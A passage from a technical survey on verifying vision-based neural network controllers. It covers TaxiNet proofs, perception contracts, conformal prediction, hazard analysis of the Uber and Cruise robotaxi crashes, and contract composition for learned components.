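Much of this research uses the same example, an aircraft that steers itself along a runway or taxiway. A network uses images from a camera on the aircraft to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. Boeing built an experimental system of this kind around a network called TaxiNet. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched automatically for conditions that would make the system fail, and found some in which the aircraft left the runway entirely. Retraining eliminated several kinds of failure, but a search cannot show that no failures remain.

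Katz and colleagues wanted a proof, and used a much smaller network with images from a flight simulator. The aircraft taxis at 5 m/s. If $\hat p$ is the estimated distance from the centreline in metres and $\hat\theta$ the estimated heading error in degrees, the steering angle is

$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta.$$

The generator from a generative adversarial network (GAN) stands in for the camera. A GAN is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from the training images. This generator takes the aircraft's true distance and heading error, plus two extra numbers, and outputs a picture of the runway. The extra numbers account for differences between pictures taken at the same distance and heading, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible.

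They then connected the generator's output to the control network's input. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, so the methods for small controllers apply to it. They divided the possible distances and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they bounded the steering angles that any generated image could cause and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next.

The runway extends 10 m to each side of the centreline. The proof shows that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position if the heading error is reasonably small. If the heading error starts below 10°, the aircraft gets close to the centreline within 16 s. After that the set of reachable cells stops changing, so the guarantee has no time limit. The analysis was inconclusive for an aircraft that starts near the edge and points outwards, which probably has no room to turn.

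This result depends on large simplifications. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) explains that Katz and colleagues reduced each image from 200 by 360 pixels in colour to 8 by 16 in greyscale, or from 216,000 numbers to 128. They replaced the original generator with a smaller network that imitates it. They also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers, because the generator often drew flawed images at the extremes.

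The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues checked how close the generated images come to the training images by finding the nearest generated image to each one. They did not expect exact matches, so the proof may cover few of the training images. The worst match had a slightly tilted edge line, at a position near the limit of the range, where an error could matter most. The check also cannot detect conditions missing from the training images, which came from 200 m of one simulated runway. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work.

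In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) address one weakness of GANs. The extra inputs have no physical meaning, so an engineer cannot tell which weather is covered by a proof for all values between −0.8 and 0.8. They trained a small image-drawing network whose extra inputs are physical quantities such as the lighting, each with a stated range. On images not used in training, it also drew the runway more accurately than the GAN, with 50,000 adjustable numbers to the GAN's 2.76 million.

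The researchers tested their verification method on a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. The car starts up to 60 m away at up to 30 m/s. A neural network estimates the distance 20 times a second from images of 32 by 32 pixels. The proof covers 11.9 s. The researchers divided the starting states into 10,000 cells and ran the analysis for two image generators, an existing greyscale GAN and their own colour model.

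| Image generator | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour model | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

An earlier method had left 38% of the greyscale cells undecided. Nearly all the undecided colour cells are ones that Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed.

Physics explains most of the failures. The car in this benchmark can slow down by at most 7.93 m/s², so it needs about 57 m to stop from 30 m/s. By hand calculation, even perfect vision and full braking could not prevent a collision from roughly 32% of the starting states. Failures occur in 35% of the cells, so the network and controller are responsible for at most a few of those percentage points.

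The benchmark's original colour network includes an attention layer, the main building block of transformers, and verifiers can compute only loose bounds on attention. Akinwande and colleagues used a simpler network with 98,000 parameters for the colour result. In a separate trial limited to 10 GPU-hours, they proved 120 cells safe with the simpler network and 10 with an attention network of the original size, 1.73 million parameters. The attention network was harder to verify but more accurate in this trial, with an average distance error of 0.17 m against 0.38 m for the simpler network.

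All of these images come from a driving simulator. Akinwande and colleagues measured how closely their generator matches the simulator, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee links the generator to a camera.

### Perception contracts

Another approach leaves images out of the proof and relies on a perception contract, which limits how wrong the network's estimate may be. The limit is chosen so that the rest of the system is safe whenever the error stays within it, and it can vary by region.

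The steering rule above shows why that helps. Suppose an aircraft is 8 m to one side of the centreline and parallel to it, and the network judges the heading correctly but misjudges the distance by up to 3 m. The estimate is between 5 m and 11 m, so the aircraft steers between 3.7° and 8.1° towards the centreline, which is safe. With the same error at 2 m from the centreline, the estimate could have the wrong sign and the aircraft could steer outwards, but it has 8 m of runway left in which to correct itself. At 8 m, an error of 9 m would steer it towards the edge with only 2 m to spare. The contract can therefore be loose near the centreline and must be stricter near the edge. (A real contract would also have to limit the heading error.)

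*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) describes how to construct such limits. For each region, a program fits the network's typical estimate to recorded data. It then analyses the controller to choose the size and shape of the permitted error around that estimate, so that the system stays safe. An ordinary program-analysis tool can then check the whole system, with the permitted estimates replacing the camera and network. Researchers have since built contracts for lane keeping and, in *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), for automatic landing. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a monitor for TaxiNet's estimates, built from automatically generated assumptions.

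The size of the network does not affect the proof, because the proof does not involve the network. Researchers must still show that the network satisfies the contract, and *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) explains that they check this only on recorded data because the real perception system is too complex. A car with a proved contract stays in its lane as long as every estimate is accurate enough, but whether every estimate will be is still an empirical question. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) adds that a contract gives no measure of the danger once the network violates it.

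### Models built from measured error rates

If a network is sometimes wrong, an engineer can measure how often and calculate the consequences. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for Boeing's TaxiNet, which has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. They used 11,108 images supplied by their industrial partner, grouped the possible distances into five classes and the headings into three, and counted the network's answers. These are the counts for heading:

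| True heading | Judged straight | Judged left | Judged right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

The first row gives a 67.5% chance (4,748 of 7,035) that the network recognises a straight heading. In the model, such probabilities replace the camera and network. At each step, the model draws an estimate at random, the controller responds to it, and the aircraft moves to a new class of distance and heading. A program called a probabilistic model checker then adds up the probability of every path on which the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far. For 30 steps, this took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop.

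The table shows zero because the network never mistook left for right in 2,101 images, so the model treats this mistake as impossible. If the network did judge an aircraft heading left to be on the centreline and heading right, the modelled aircraft would turn further left, past the permitted angle. Seeing no such mistake in 2,101 images is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 1 in 700 (at 95% confidence). Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals to allow for limited data, but left out transitions that never occurred. Even with those left out, the calculation could not get beyond four steps in two hours.

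The model also treats each error as independent of the one before, as in Pai's calculation for the "No Entry" sign, although successive images are nearly identical. It also assumes that the images seen in operation come from the same fixed distribution as the measured ones. Watson and colleagues tested this second assumption by dividing the TaxiNet images into bright and dark. The network judged the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. For an aircraft at least 90% likely to start centred and straight, they calculated that the worst-case probability of straying too far from the centreline within 40 steps was 3.0% in bright light and 55.1% in the dark. A model built from the pooled images gave 30.7%, which is about ten times the figure for bright light and far below the figure for the dark.

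Separate models for different conditions help only with the conditions that somebody thought to separate. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) adds a check for new environments. It replaces each measured probability with an interval and calculates the worst-case chance of failure for any probabilities within the intervals. It then uses runs from the new environment to estimate how likely it is that the error rates there fall within the same intervals. For example, the result might be that the model is 90% likely to cover a new airport and that, if it does, at least 95% of runs are safe. This makes validation part of the calculation, but it requires data from the new airport that include the aircraft's true position.

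### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a list of past errors into a limit that the next error will respect with a chosen probability. It works with any network of any size. Suppose an engineer tests a distance estimator on nine new images and sorts the errors, in metres:

$$0.2,\; 0.3,\; 0.4,\; 0.5,\; 0.6,\; 0.8,\; 0.9,\; 1.4,\; 2.6$$

If the tenth error comes from the same source as the other nine, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. It therefore has an 80% chance of being in the first eight places, which means that it is no larger than the eighth error on the list, 1.4 m. If the network then estimates 40 m, the 80% interval is 38.6 m to 41.4 m. In general, for $N$ errors and a permitted failure probability $\alpha$, the limit is the error in position

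$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 90% coverage, $k$ is 9 and the limit is 2.6 m. For 95%, $k$ is 10, but the list has only nine errors, so there is no finite limit. At least 19 errors are necessary for 95% coverage, and almost a billion for a failure probability of one in a billion.

The coverage is also an average over all the situations in the data. A 95% interval for TaxiNet could almost always contain the true value in bright light but often miss it in the dark.

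The argument does not depend on the shape of the error distribution, but it requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the ten is equally likely. This assumption fails in driving because errors on successive images from one run are related.

As in imitation learning, the controller's own errors also change which inputs come next. TaxiNet recognised its distance class in 84% of images taken on the centreline but in only 25% of those from the far left of the taxiway. If an engineer collects errors while a pilot keeps the aircraft centred, most of them will be small, and the resulting limit no longer holds when the network steers. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) describes the same effect for controllers that predict how others will move. Engineers cannot avoid the problem by collecting data once with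 the network in control and then improving the controller. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes that a limit is valid only for the controller that produced the data.

Engineers can correct for a limited change by widening the interval, as *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) does. For instance, if no event's probability changes by more than 3 percentage points, an interval with 98% coverage on the old data still has at least 95% on the new. Engineers need a basis for the 3-point limit, just as they do for the allowance $w$ for model mismatch. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), such quantities are hard to evaluate in practice, especially with high-dimensional data.

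### Limits that depend on the state

Exchangeability can hold between whole runs even when it fails between images. If the same controller starts each run from a randomly chosen state, an engineer can record the largest error in each run and apply the procedure to those maximums. Nineteen runs are enough for a finite 95% limit that covers an entire run. Setting a separate limit for each of 90 steps, with the 5% divided equally among them, would take 1,799 runs.

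If the network makes large errors in only a few places, a single error limit for the whole run is looser than necessary everywhere else. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, divide the states into regions and set a limit for each from the largest error that each run produces there. They divide the permitted 5% failure probability among the regions, so that all the limits hold at once with at least 95% probability. A reachability tool then uses the known equations of motion to compute a set of states that covers any error up to the limit for the current region. A new run stays inside this set with at least 95% probability. An earlier version, *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), tested the method on the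 first of their two examples.

That example is a simulated car with a weak engine that must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimates its position from greyscale images of 400 by 600 pixels. Geng and colleagues simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps and used half to set the error limits and half to test them. With seven regions, the computed sets were about 21% smaller than the best sets from time-dependent limits, and 95.2% of the test runs stayed within the error limits. The calculation took 256 hours instead of 48, because the tool has to follow each region separately when the set crosses a boundary.

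The second example is a tenth-scale racing car that uses lidar instead of a camera. The proof covers 50 steps, or 5 s, as the car goes round a corner. The computed set stays at least 20.95 cm from the walls, a small gain over the 19.99 cm for the best time-based limits. This calculation took 212 hours.

Geng and colleagues describe the first example as a test under distribution shift because they blurred the images after training the network. But they also used blurred images to set the limits, so the result does not cover an unexpected change that comes later. The 95% probability is also far below what safety engineers need. A system with a 5% chance of leaving its computed set in every 5 s run could leave it 36 times an hour. The proof would no longer apply after a departure, though not every departure would be a crash.

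### End-to-end and vision-language-action controllers

The methods reach different sizes of network and lengths of time:

| Study | Sensor input | Perception network | Time covered | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | 8 × 16 greyscale | Small enough for a verifier | Unlimited | Every generated image |
| Akinwande and colleagues, colour | 32 × 32 colour | 98,000 adjustable numbers | 11.9 s | Every generated image, 47% of starting cells so far |
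| Păsăreanu and colleagues | 360 × 200 colour | 24 layers | 30 steps, or 4 with confidence intervals | A probability, if the measured error rates hold |
| Watson and colleagues | 360 × 200 colour | 24 layers | 40 steps | A probability for bright or dark images |
| Geng and colleagues, hill | 400 × 600 greyscale | Two convolutional and two dense hidden layers | 90 steps | 95% of runs like the recorded ones |
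| Geng and colleagues, racing | 21 lidar readings | Three convolutional and two dense hidden layers, plus a filter | 5 s | 95% of runs like the recorded ones |

In the first two rows, the proof includes the network itself, and the images are tiny. The other methods can use larger images and networks because they replace the network with a summary of its measured errors.

Most of these summaries compare the network's estimate of the state with the true state. An end-to-end controller turns images directly into commands, so there may be no estimate to compare. An image generator can still be used, because combining it with the controller gives a network that maps states to commands. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) studies generators that produce one image for each state. Akinwande and colleagues note that these are easier to verify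 but leave out the variation in lighting and weather that makes the problem hard.

Vision-language-action models also take an instruction in words. They typically have billions of parameters, about a thousand times as many as the attention network for which Akinwande and colleagues proved 10 cells in 10 GPU-hours. Zheng and colleagues conclude that scale and specification are severe problems for directly verifying large foundation models. They propose that such a model should pass on a structured description of the scene and never control the machine directly. The model would state its uncertainty and could answer "unknown", and engineers would concentrate their proofs on the parts that use the description. Zheng and colleagues give state-dependent conformal limits as one way to state the uncertainty.

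*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) takes a similar approach to robots. It argues that a vision-language-action model has no representation of what its actions will cause and no way to decline to act. The paper therefore treats the model's outputs as proposals for another component to evaluate.

Conformal prediction can still give a modest guarantee for the whole robot, because it needs only a measured outcome. If an engineer records the arm's closest distance to a person in each of 19 exchangeable runs, there is at least a 95% chance that the arm will come no closer in the next run than the smallest distance recorded. The next run has to involve the same kinds of room, task and person, and the guarantee no longer applies once the developer retrains the model.

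## What goes wrong between components that each work as specified?

Limiting one component's errors does not determine how the rest of the system will use its output. A Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) states that the self-driving system reported no sensor or system failure on that trip.

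### Tempe, 2018

The car was travelling at about 44 mph (20 m/s) when its radar detected the woman, 5.6 s before impact and roughly 107 m away. The software gave each detected object a label (vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other") and then predicted its path. This is what it made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
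| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

To predict that someone will walk across a lane, software has to compare her positions at different times. Uber's software stored those positions but stopped using them whenever its label for her changed, which left it with a single position and no speed. When a label lasted long enough, the software assumed the usual goal for that type of object. For a vehicle or bicycle, that goal was to follow its lane, but she was walking across the lanes the whole time.

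Part of the fault lay in the perception software, which assigned the wrong labels. But wrong labels are normal in a system under development, and the prediction software discarded the object's tracking history with each one. That loss was decisive because the car still had room to stop 2.5 s before impact, when it was about 48 m away. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and also limited how quickly the braking could build up, but by hand calculation the car could have stopped within those limits in about 42 m.

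The software recognised an emergency 1.2 s before impact, but the car did not brake for another second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when it began. By the time it ended, the braking that the software was permitted to use could no longer prevent the collision. Uber had specified a gentle slowdown and an audible alert for that case, rather than maximum braking to reduce the force of the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 s before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. If the software had commanded full braking when the delay began, the impact speed would have been roughly 15 mph, assuming that the brakes took 0.2 s to respond and then slowed the car at the 0.92 g that police estimated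 for that road.

The Volvo also had a factory system that brakes for pedestrians. Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with the factory system on, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

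The operator was the remaining safeguard, but she was streaming video on her phone. She had spent 34% of the driving time looking down, and she looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators as contributing causes. An attentive driver would probably have avoided the collision, but the system gave no alert during the second when its design relied most on the operator.

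Two of these failures, the mislabelling and the operator's inattention, each occurred within a single part of the system. A third was a missing requirement, since the software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The others occurred at the interfaces between labelling and prediction, between the emergency software and the operator, and between Uber's computer and Volvo's brakes.

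Uber changed all three interfaces afterwards. The new software dropped the one-second delay and kept an object's past positions when its label changed. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on priorities for the brakes. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, when Uber ran the revised software on the recorded sensor data, the software started to brake more than 4 s before the original time of impact. That version also included other improvements, and its developers knew which crash it had to prevent.

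### San Francisco, 2023

A later robotaxi collision also involved a pedestrian whom the software had detected and then lost. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from an investigation commissioned by Cruise, the car's operator. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in the lane next to the Cruise car and propelled her into its path. The Cruise software had been tracking her for more than half a minute, but it lost track of her about a second after that first impact and detected her only intermittently from then on. She entered the car's lane 0.78 s before it reached her. Braking immediately would have avoided contact, but the car sent its braking command half a second after she entered the lane and hit her at 18.6 mph.

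The car stopped with the woman underneath it. The collision detector had misclassified the impact as a side collision, partly because the car's own body hid her from the lidar. After a side collision, the car was supposed to pull over out of traffic, which makes sense after a scrape with another vehicle. It started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged her 20 feet (6 m) before wheel slip triggered another stop. One camera had her legs in view throughout. The car was already moving when remote staff connected to it.

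The investigators identified no hardware or software failure. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) attributes the dragging to the choice of response after the collision, and estimates that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At an average of 20 mph, that is once every 500,000 to 5 million hours. Cruise wrote that the car "braked aggressively" before the impact, but by Koopman's account it had slowed by only half a mile per hour.

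### Hazard analysis for interactions

Engineers traditionally look for hazards by asking how each part could fail. In failure modes and effects analysis, they list the parts and work out the consequences of each failure. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that such methods are sound only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as in the system, and have no feedback loops between them. A closed-loop system has feedback between its parts by definition, so it does not meet the last condition.

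The Mars Polar Lander is one example. Its software had to shut down the descent engines when sensors on the legs detected touchdown, but the sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but nobody included them in the software requirements, so the software shut the engines down 40 m above the surface. The sensors behaved as expected and the software met its requirements, so a search for broken parts would have found nothing.

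Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. Analysts name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, and draw the system as controllers that send commands and receive feedback. They then ask how each command could be unsafe and why a controller might issue it anyway, and turn the answers into safety requirements.

A recent incident makes a convenient exercise. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. STPA uses four kinds of unsafe command, which *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted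 Mammography Support* (2026) also sets out for a medical robot. Applied to the bus, they might look like this:

| Kind of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| Needed but missing | The car never brakes for the bus |
| Given when it is unsafe | The worker clears the car to proceed with the stop arms out |
| Wrong time or order | The car moves off before the worker replies |
| Ends too soon or lasts too long | The car stops, but sets off before the last child has crossed |

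Analysts would next look for causes of the wrong clearance. The video might have been late or blurred, the wording confusing, or the worker used to needless queries. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. A part-by-part analysis could stop at "human error", while STPA would lead to requirements for the exchange between car and worker, for example that a single "No" cannot release the car while its own cameras still detect an extended stop arm.

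The distinction matters when a company fixes the problem. Waymo said it had finished updating its cars' software in November 2025. Most of the incidents US regulators are now examining happened after that, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Reuters does not break the incidents down by cause, but the Austin case is one way a car with updated software could still pass a bus.

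Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. But they are the method's main advocates, and a longer list of scenarios is not necessarily better. STPA also gives no failure probability, so it cannot be used to show that a system meets a numerical target. The case for STPA is strongest for accidents like the lander's, which older methods have no natural way to list.

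Learned controllers make it harder to work out why an unsafe action might occur, because analysts cannot read a network as they would hand-written code. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) therefore divide the mission rather than the controller. They trained a simulated delivery drone on its whole task, then examined it separately in take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. Their method calls for introducing disturbances in each phase, such as sensor noise, wind and delays of up to five frames, to find which cause unsafe actions. This turns part of the hazard analysis into testing, and they acknowledge that it gives no formal guarantee.

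Learned controllers may also lack safety features that analysts are used to finding. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers*, compared 31 conventional controllers with 31 that use AI, all built in Simulink, a common engineering tool. Conventional designs often contain blocks that enforce a limit, such as a maximum current. These blocks were largely absent from the AI designs, although the 13 practitioners surveyed expected them. Developers may have taught the network to respect the limit during training, but an inspector then has no block to trace the requirement to. The models came from public repositories, examples and benchmarks, so commercial products may differ.

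### When backups fail together

Engineers usually compensate for an unreliable part by installing several. Suppose a car has three pedestrian detectors that each miss one pedestrian in a thousand, and it brakes if any of them responds. If the misses are independent, all three will miss the same pedestrian one time in a billion, a target that no learned component comes near on its own.

Now suppose that 10% of each detector's misses have a cause that affects all three, such as thick fog. With $p = 0.001$ for one detector and $\beta = 0.1$ for the shared fraction,

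$$\Pr(\text{all three miss}) \approx \beta p + \bigl((1-\beta)\,p\bigr)^3 \approx 10^{-4} + 7 \times 10^{-10}.$$

The result is about one in ten thousand, which is 100,000 times worse than the figure that assumes independence and only ten times better than a single detector. A fourth detector would make no noticeable difference. To get back to about one in a billion, shared causes would have to account for no more than about one in every million misses.

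Failures can coincide even without a common fault. Suppose 1% of pedestrians are hard to detect because of darkness or odd clothing, and each detector misses 10% of those and none of the rest. Each detector's overall miss rate is still one in a thousand. Even if the three detectors fail independently on the hard cases, they all miss with probability $0.01 \times 0.1^3$, or one in 100,000. Networks trained on similar photographs probably do poorly on similar scenes, so this overlap is likely.

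Using different kinds of sensors helps only to the extent that their outputs stay separate. The radar, lidar and cameras on Uber's test car all fed the same tracking software. The Volvo braking system was more independent, but it shared radio frequencies and a brake module with Uber's system. The human backup was not independent either, because people can pay less attention as a machine becomes more reliable. The NTSB calls this automation complacency and describes the operator's distraction as a typical effect of it.

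The one-in-a-billion figure also depends on letting any one detector stop the car, which roughly triples the false alarms. Requiring two of the three to agree reduces false alarms, but the car then misses a pedestrian whenever two detectors fail, which happens about three times in a million if failures are fully independent. Redundancy is worth having, and it would probably have saved the woman in Tempe. But multiplying failure rates is justified only with evidence that the failures are independent, and a figure of one in a billion would require extraordinarily strong evidence.

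### Composing contracts

Contracts make the connection between components explicit. Each one pairs an assumption $A$ about a component's surroundings with a guarantee $G$ about its behaviour. Suppose component 1 feeds component 2, and $E$ describes the conditions in which the system operates. If both components satisfy their contracts, and

$$E \Rightarrow A_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad (E \text{ and } G_1) \Rightarrow A_2,$$

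then $G_2$ holds whenever $E$ does. Nobody has to analyse the two components together.

Take a car that approaches a parked lorry at up to 30 m/s in daylight on a dry road:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception unit | Daylight, a clean lens, a lorry within 120 m | A distance every 0.1 s, accurate to 2 m when the camera took the image and at most 0.1 s old |
| Braking controller | A distance every 0.1 s that is never more than 5 m too long, a speed of at most 30 m/s, and brakes that deliver 5 m/s² | The car stops before the lorry |

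The car covers 3 m in 0.1 s, so the reported distance can be at most 2 + 3 = 5 m too long, which is exactly the error the controller allows. The controller's proof adds this 5 m to the 90 m the car needs to stop and the 3 m it may travel before the next decision, for a total of 98 m. If the controller brakes as soon as the reported distance is 98 m or less, the car stops before it runs out of room. This ignores the time the brakes take to build up force.

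Now suppose the supplier delivers a network that is more accurate, to within 1 m, but takes longer to run, so its distances are up to 0.3 s old. The error can reach 1 + 9 = 10 m, and the contracts are no longer compatible. In the worst case, the car starts to brake 85 m from the lorry and hits it at about 7 m/s. Testing the network alone would show an improvement, but a one-line check of the contracts exposes the problem.

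For a learned component, this scheme is difficult to apply because some of the assumptions are hard to check. Speed is easy to measure, but whether the lens is clean is not. The most important assumption is often that the images resemble the training data, and nobody can state that precisely enough for a program to check it with certainty. If an assumption fails undetected, nobody knows that the guarantee no longer applies.

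The guarantees are also usually statistical, and the proof about braking does not cover what happens after the perception unit violates its contract. Adding the components' failure probabilities gives an upper bound on the chance that any of them fails, even if the failures are related. However, each probability must hold under the conditions that the rest of the system creates.

Those conditions lead to circular dependence. Hard braking dips the car's nose and shifts the lorry in the image, so the perception unit might estimate distances accurately only if the controller brakes smoothly, while the controller brakes smoothly only if those distances are accurate. These two statements don't prove that either component works, because they are also true of a car in which both have gone wrong. Engineers avoid the circularity by reasoning forwards in time. They show that every guarantee holds at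 the start, and that if all of them have held up to now, they hold for one more step. This argument is weaker when a guarantee is statistical, because every step adds another chance of failure.

### A network inside a machine-checked proof

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, carried out such an argument with computers checking the reasoning. An interactive theorem prover is a program in which a person constructs a proof and the computer checks every step. It can handle general mathematics but is badly suited to the thousands of numbers in a network, which network verifiers handle well. They divide the work accordingly. If $N$ is the network, $\psi$ a requirement on it, and $\Phi$ the safety requirement for the whole system, they prove

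$$\psi(N) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{for every function } f,\;\; \psi(f) \Rightarrow \Phi(\text{system containing } f).$$

A verifier proves the left-hand statement and a person proves the right-hand one in the theorem prover, without looking inside the network.

Their main example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. At each step $k$ the wind speed $w_k$ changes by at most 1, and the car's sideways position $p_k$ changes by its sideways velocity plus the wind. A sensor reports the position with an error $e_k$ of at most 0.25, so its reading is $s_k = p_k + e_k$. The network takes the last two readings and outputs a change in velocity, $f(s_k, s_{k-1})$. The requirement on the network is that, for readings between −3.25 and 3.25,

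$$|r_k| < 1.25, \qquad \text{where } r_k = f(s_k, s_{k-1}) + 2s_k - s_{k-1}.$$

These numbers look arbitrary, but a short calculation explains them. When one substitutes the equations of motion, the old positions and the velocity cancel, leaving

$$p_{k+1} = (w_{k+1} - w_k) - 2e_k + e_{k-1} + r_k.$$

The first three terms on the right are at most 1, 0.5 and 0.25 in size, and the last is below 1.25, so the car is always less than 3 units from the centre. Its next reading is then within 3.25, the range for which the verifier checked the network, so the same argument applies at the next step. The guarantee therefore holds indefinitely, even though the network and the car's position depend on each other.

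Daggitt and colleagues completed the proof in the theorem provers Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Engineers write the network's requirement once, in a language called Vehicle, which translates it for the training software, the verifier and the prover. In the only earlier attempt Daggitt's team knows of, researchers joined the two halves of the proof by hand, so no program checked that both used the same statement of the requirement. Daggitt's team also used Rocq to prove that a model of a medical device, whose state changes continuously, stays safe indefinitely. They believe this is the first such proof in a general-purpose prover.

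The crosswind example shows that contract composition can work for a neural network, with a machine-checked connection between the two proofs, but it does not make the network easier to specify. The network in the example has two inputs, and the proof assumes a limit on the sensor's error. For a camera, establishing that limit is the hard part. The result also depends on the verifier's output being correct and on the implemented network matching its mathematical formula, so the rounding problems described earlier still matter.

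### Symbolic interfaces for foundation models

A vision-language-action model has no two-number input for which an engineer could write a requirement like $\psi$. The agenda that Zheng and colleagues published in October 2026 would change the system's design to create places for such requirements. The foundation model would pass a symbolic world model, an explicit record of objects, their positions and their relationships, to conventional software, which would use it to choose the actions.

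A contract would govern the record, covering object names and units, the model's uncertainty and "unknown" answers, how long each observation remains valid and what evidence supports it. Test designers would use the record to generate scenarios, and verifiers would prove properties of the software that reads it. Monitors would check the record during operation, with a trusted controller ready to take over. A foundation model could help draft the contracts, but independent tools would have to check the drafts. Engineers would update the contracts whenever the model, its training data or its operational domain changed.

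No complete system yet demonstrates this research programme. Zheng and colleagues accept that writing a contract guarantees nothing by itself, and that in an open world the link between what a sensor records and a symbol such as "pedestrian" will often be incomplete.

The Tempe crash is a good argument against relying too heavily on such interfaces, because the Uber car already had one. Its categories were "vehicle", "bicycle", "pedestrian" and "other", and a person pushing a bicycle fitted none of them neatly. The sensors had measured her position for more than five seconds, but the software lost much of that information when it converted the measurements into symbols. Letting the software answer "unknown" would not have been enough, because reporting uncertainty protects people only if the next component responds cautiously. "Other" already meant "unknown" in effect, and the software treated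 objects with that label as stationary.

But because the interface was explicit, investigators could find the fault by reading each label and predicted path in the records, and Uber could correct the rule that discarded the past positions. A single network from camera to steering wheel might not have had such a rule, but it might also have left no record of why the car failed to brake.

Developers such as Tesla and Wayve are nevertheless moving towards end-to-end models. These models can use details that a list of objects would omit, such as a pedestrian's glance over the shoulder. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that end-to-end training may improve performance. If end-to-end models drive better on average, a company that insists on checkable interfaces may have to accept worse performance.

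A developer can train an end-to-end model to output a list of objects alongside its driving decision. The list may help engineers understand a failure, but the decision need not depend on it, so proving a property of the list does not prove anything about the driving. Contracts can still govern the model's final commands, for instance by limiting the car's speed near a school bus, but enforcing that limit requires a component outside the model that can recognise the bus.

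## How much can testing and simulation show?

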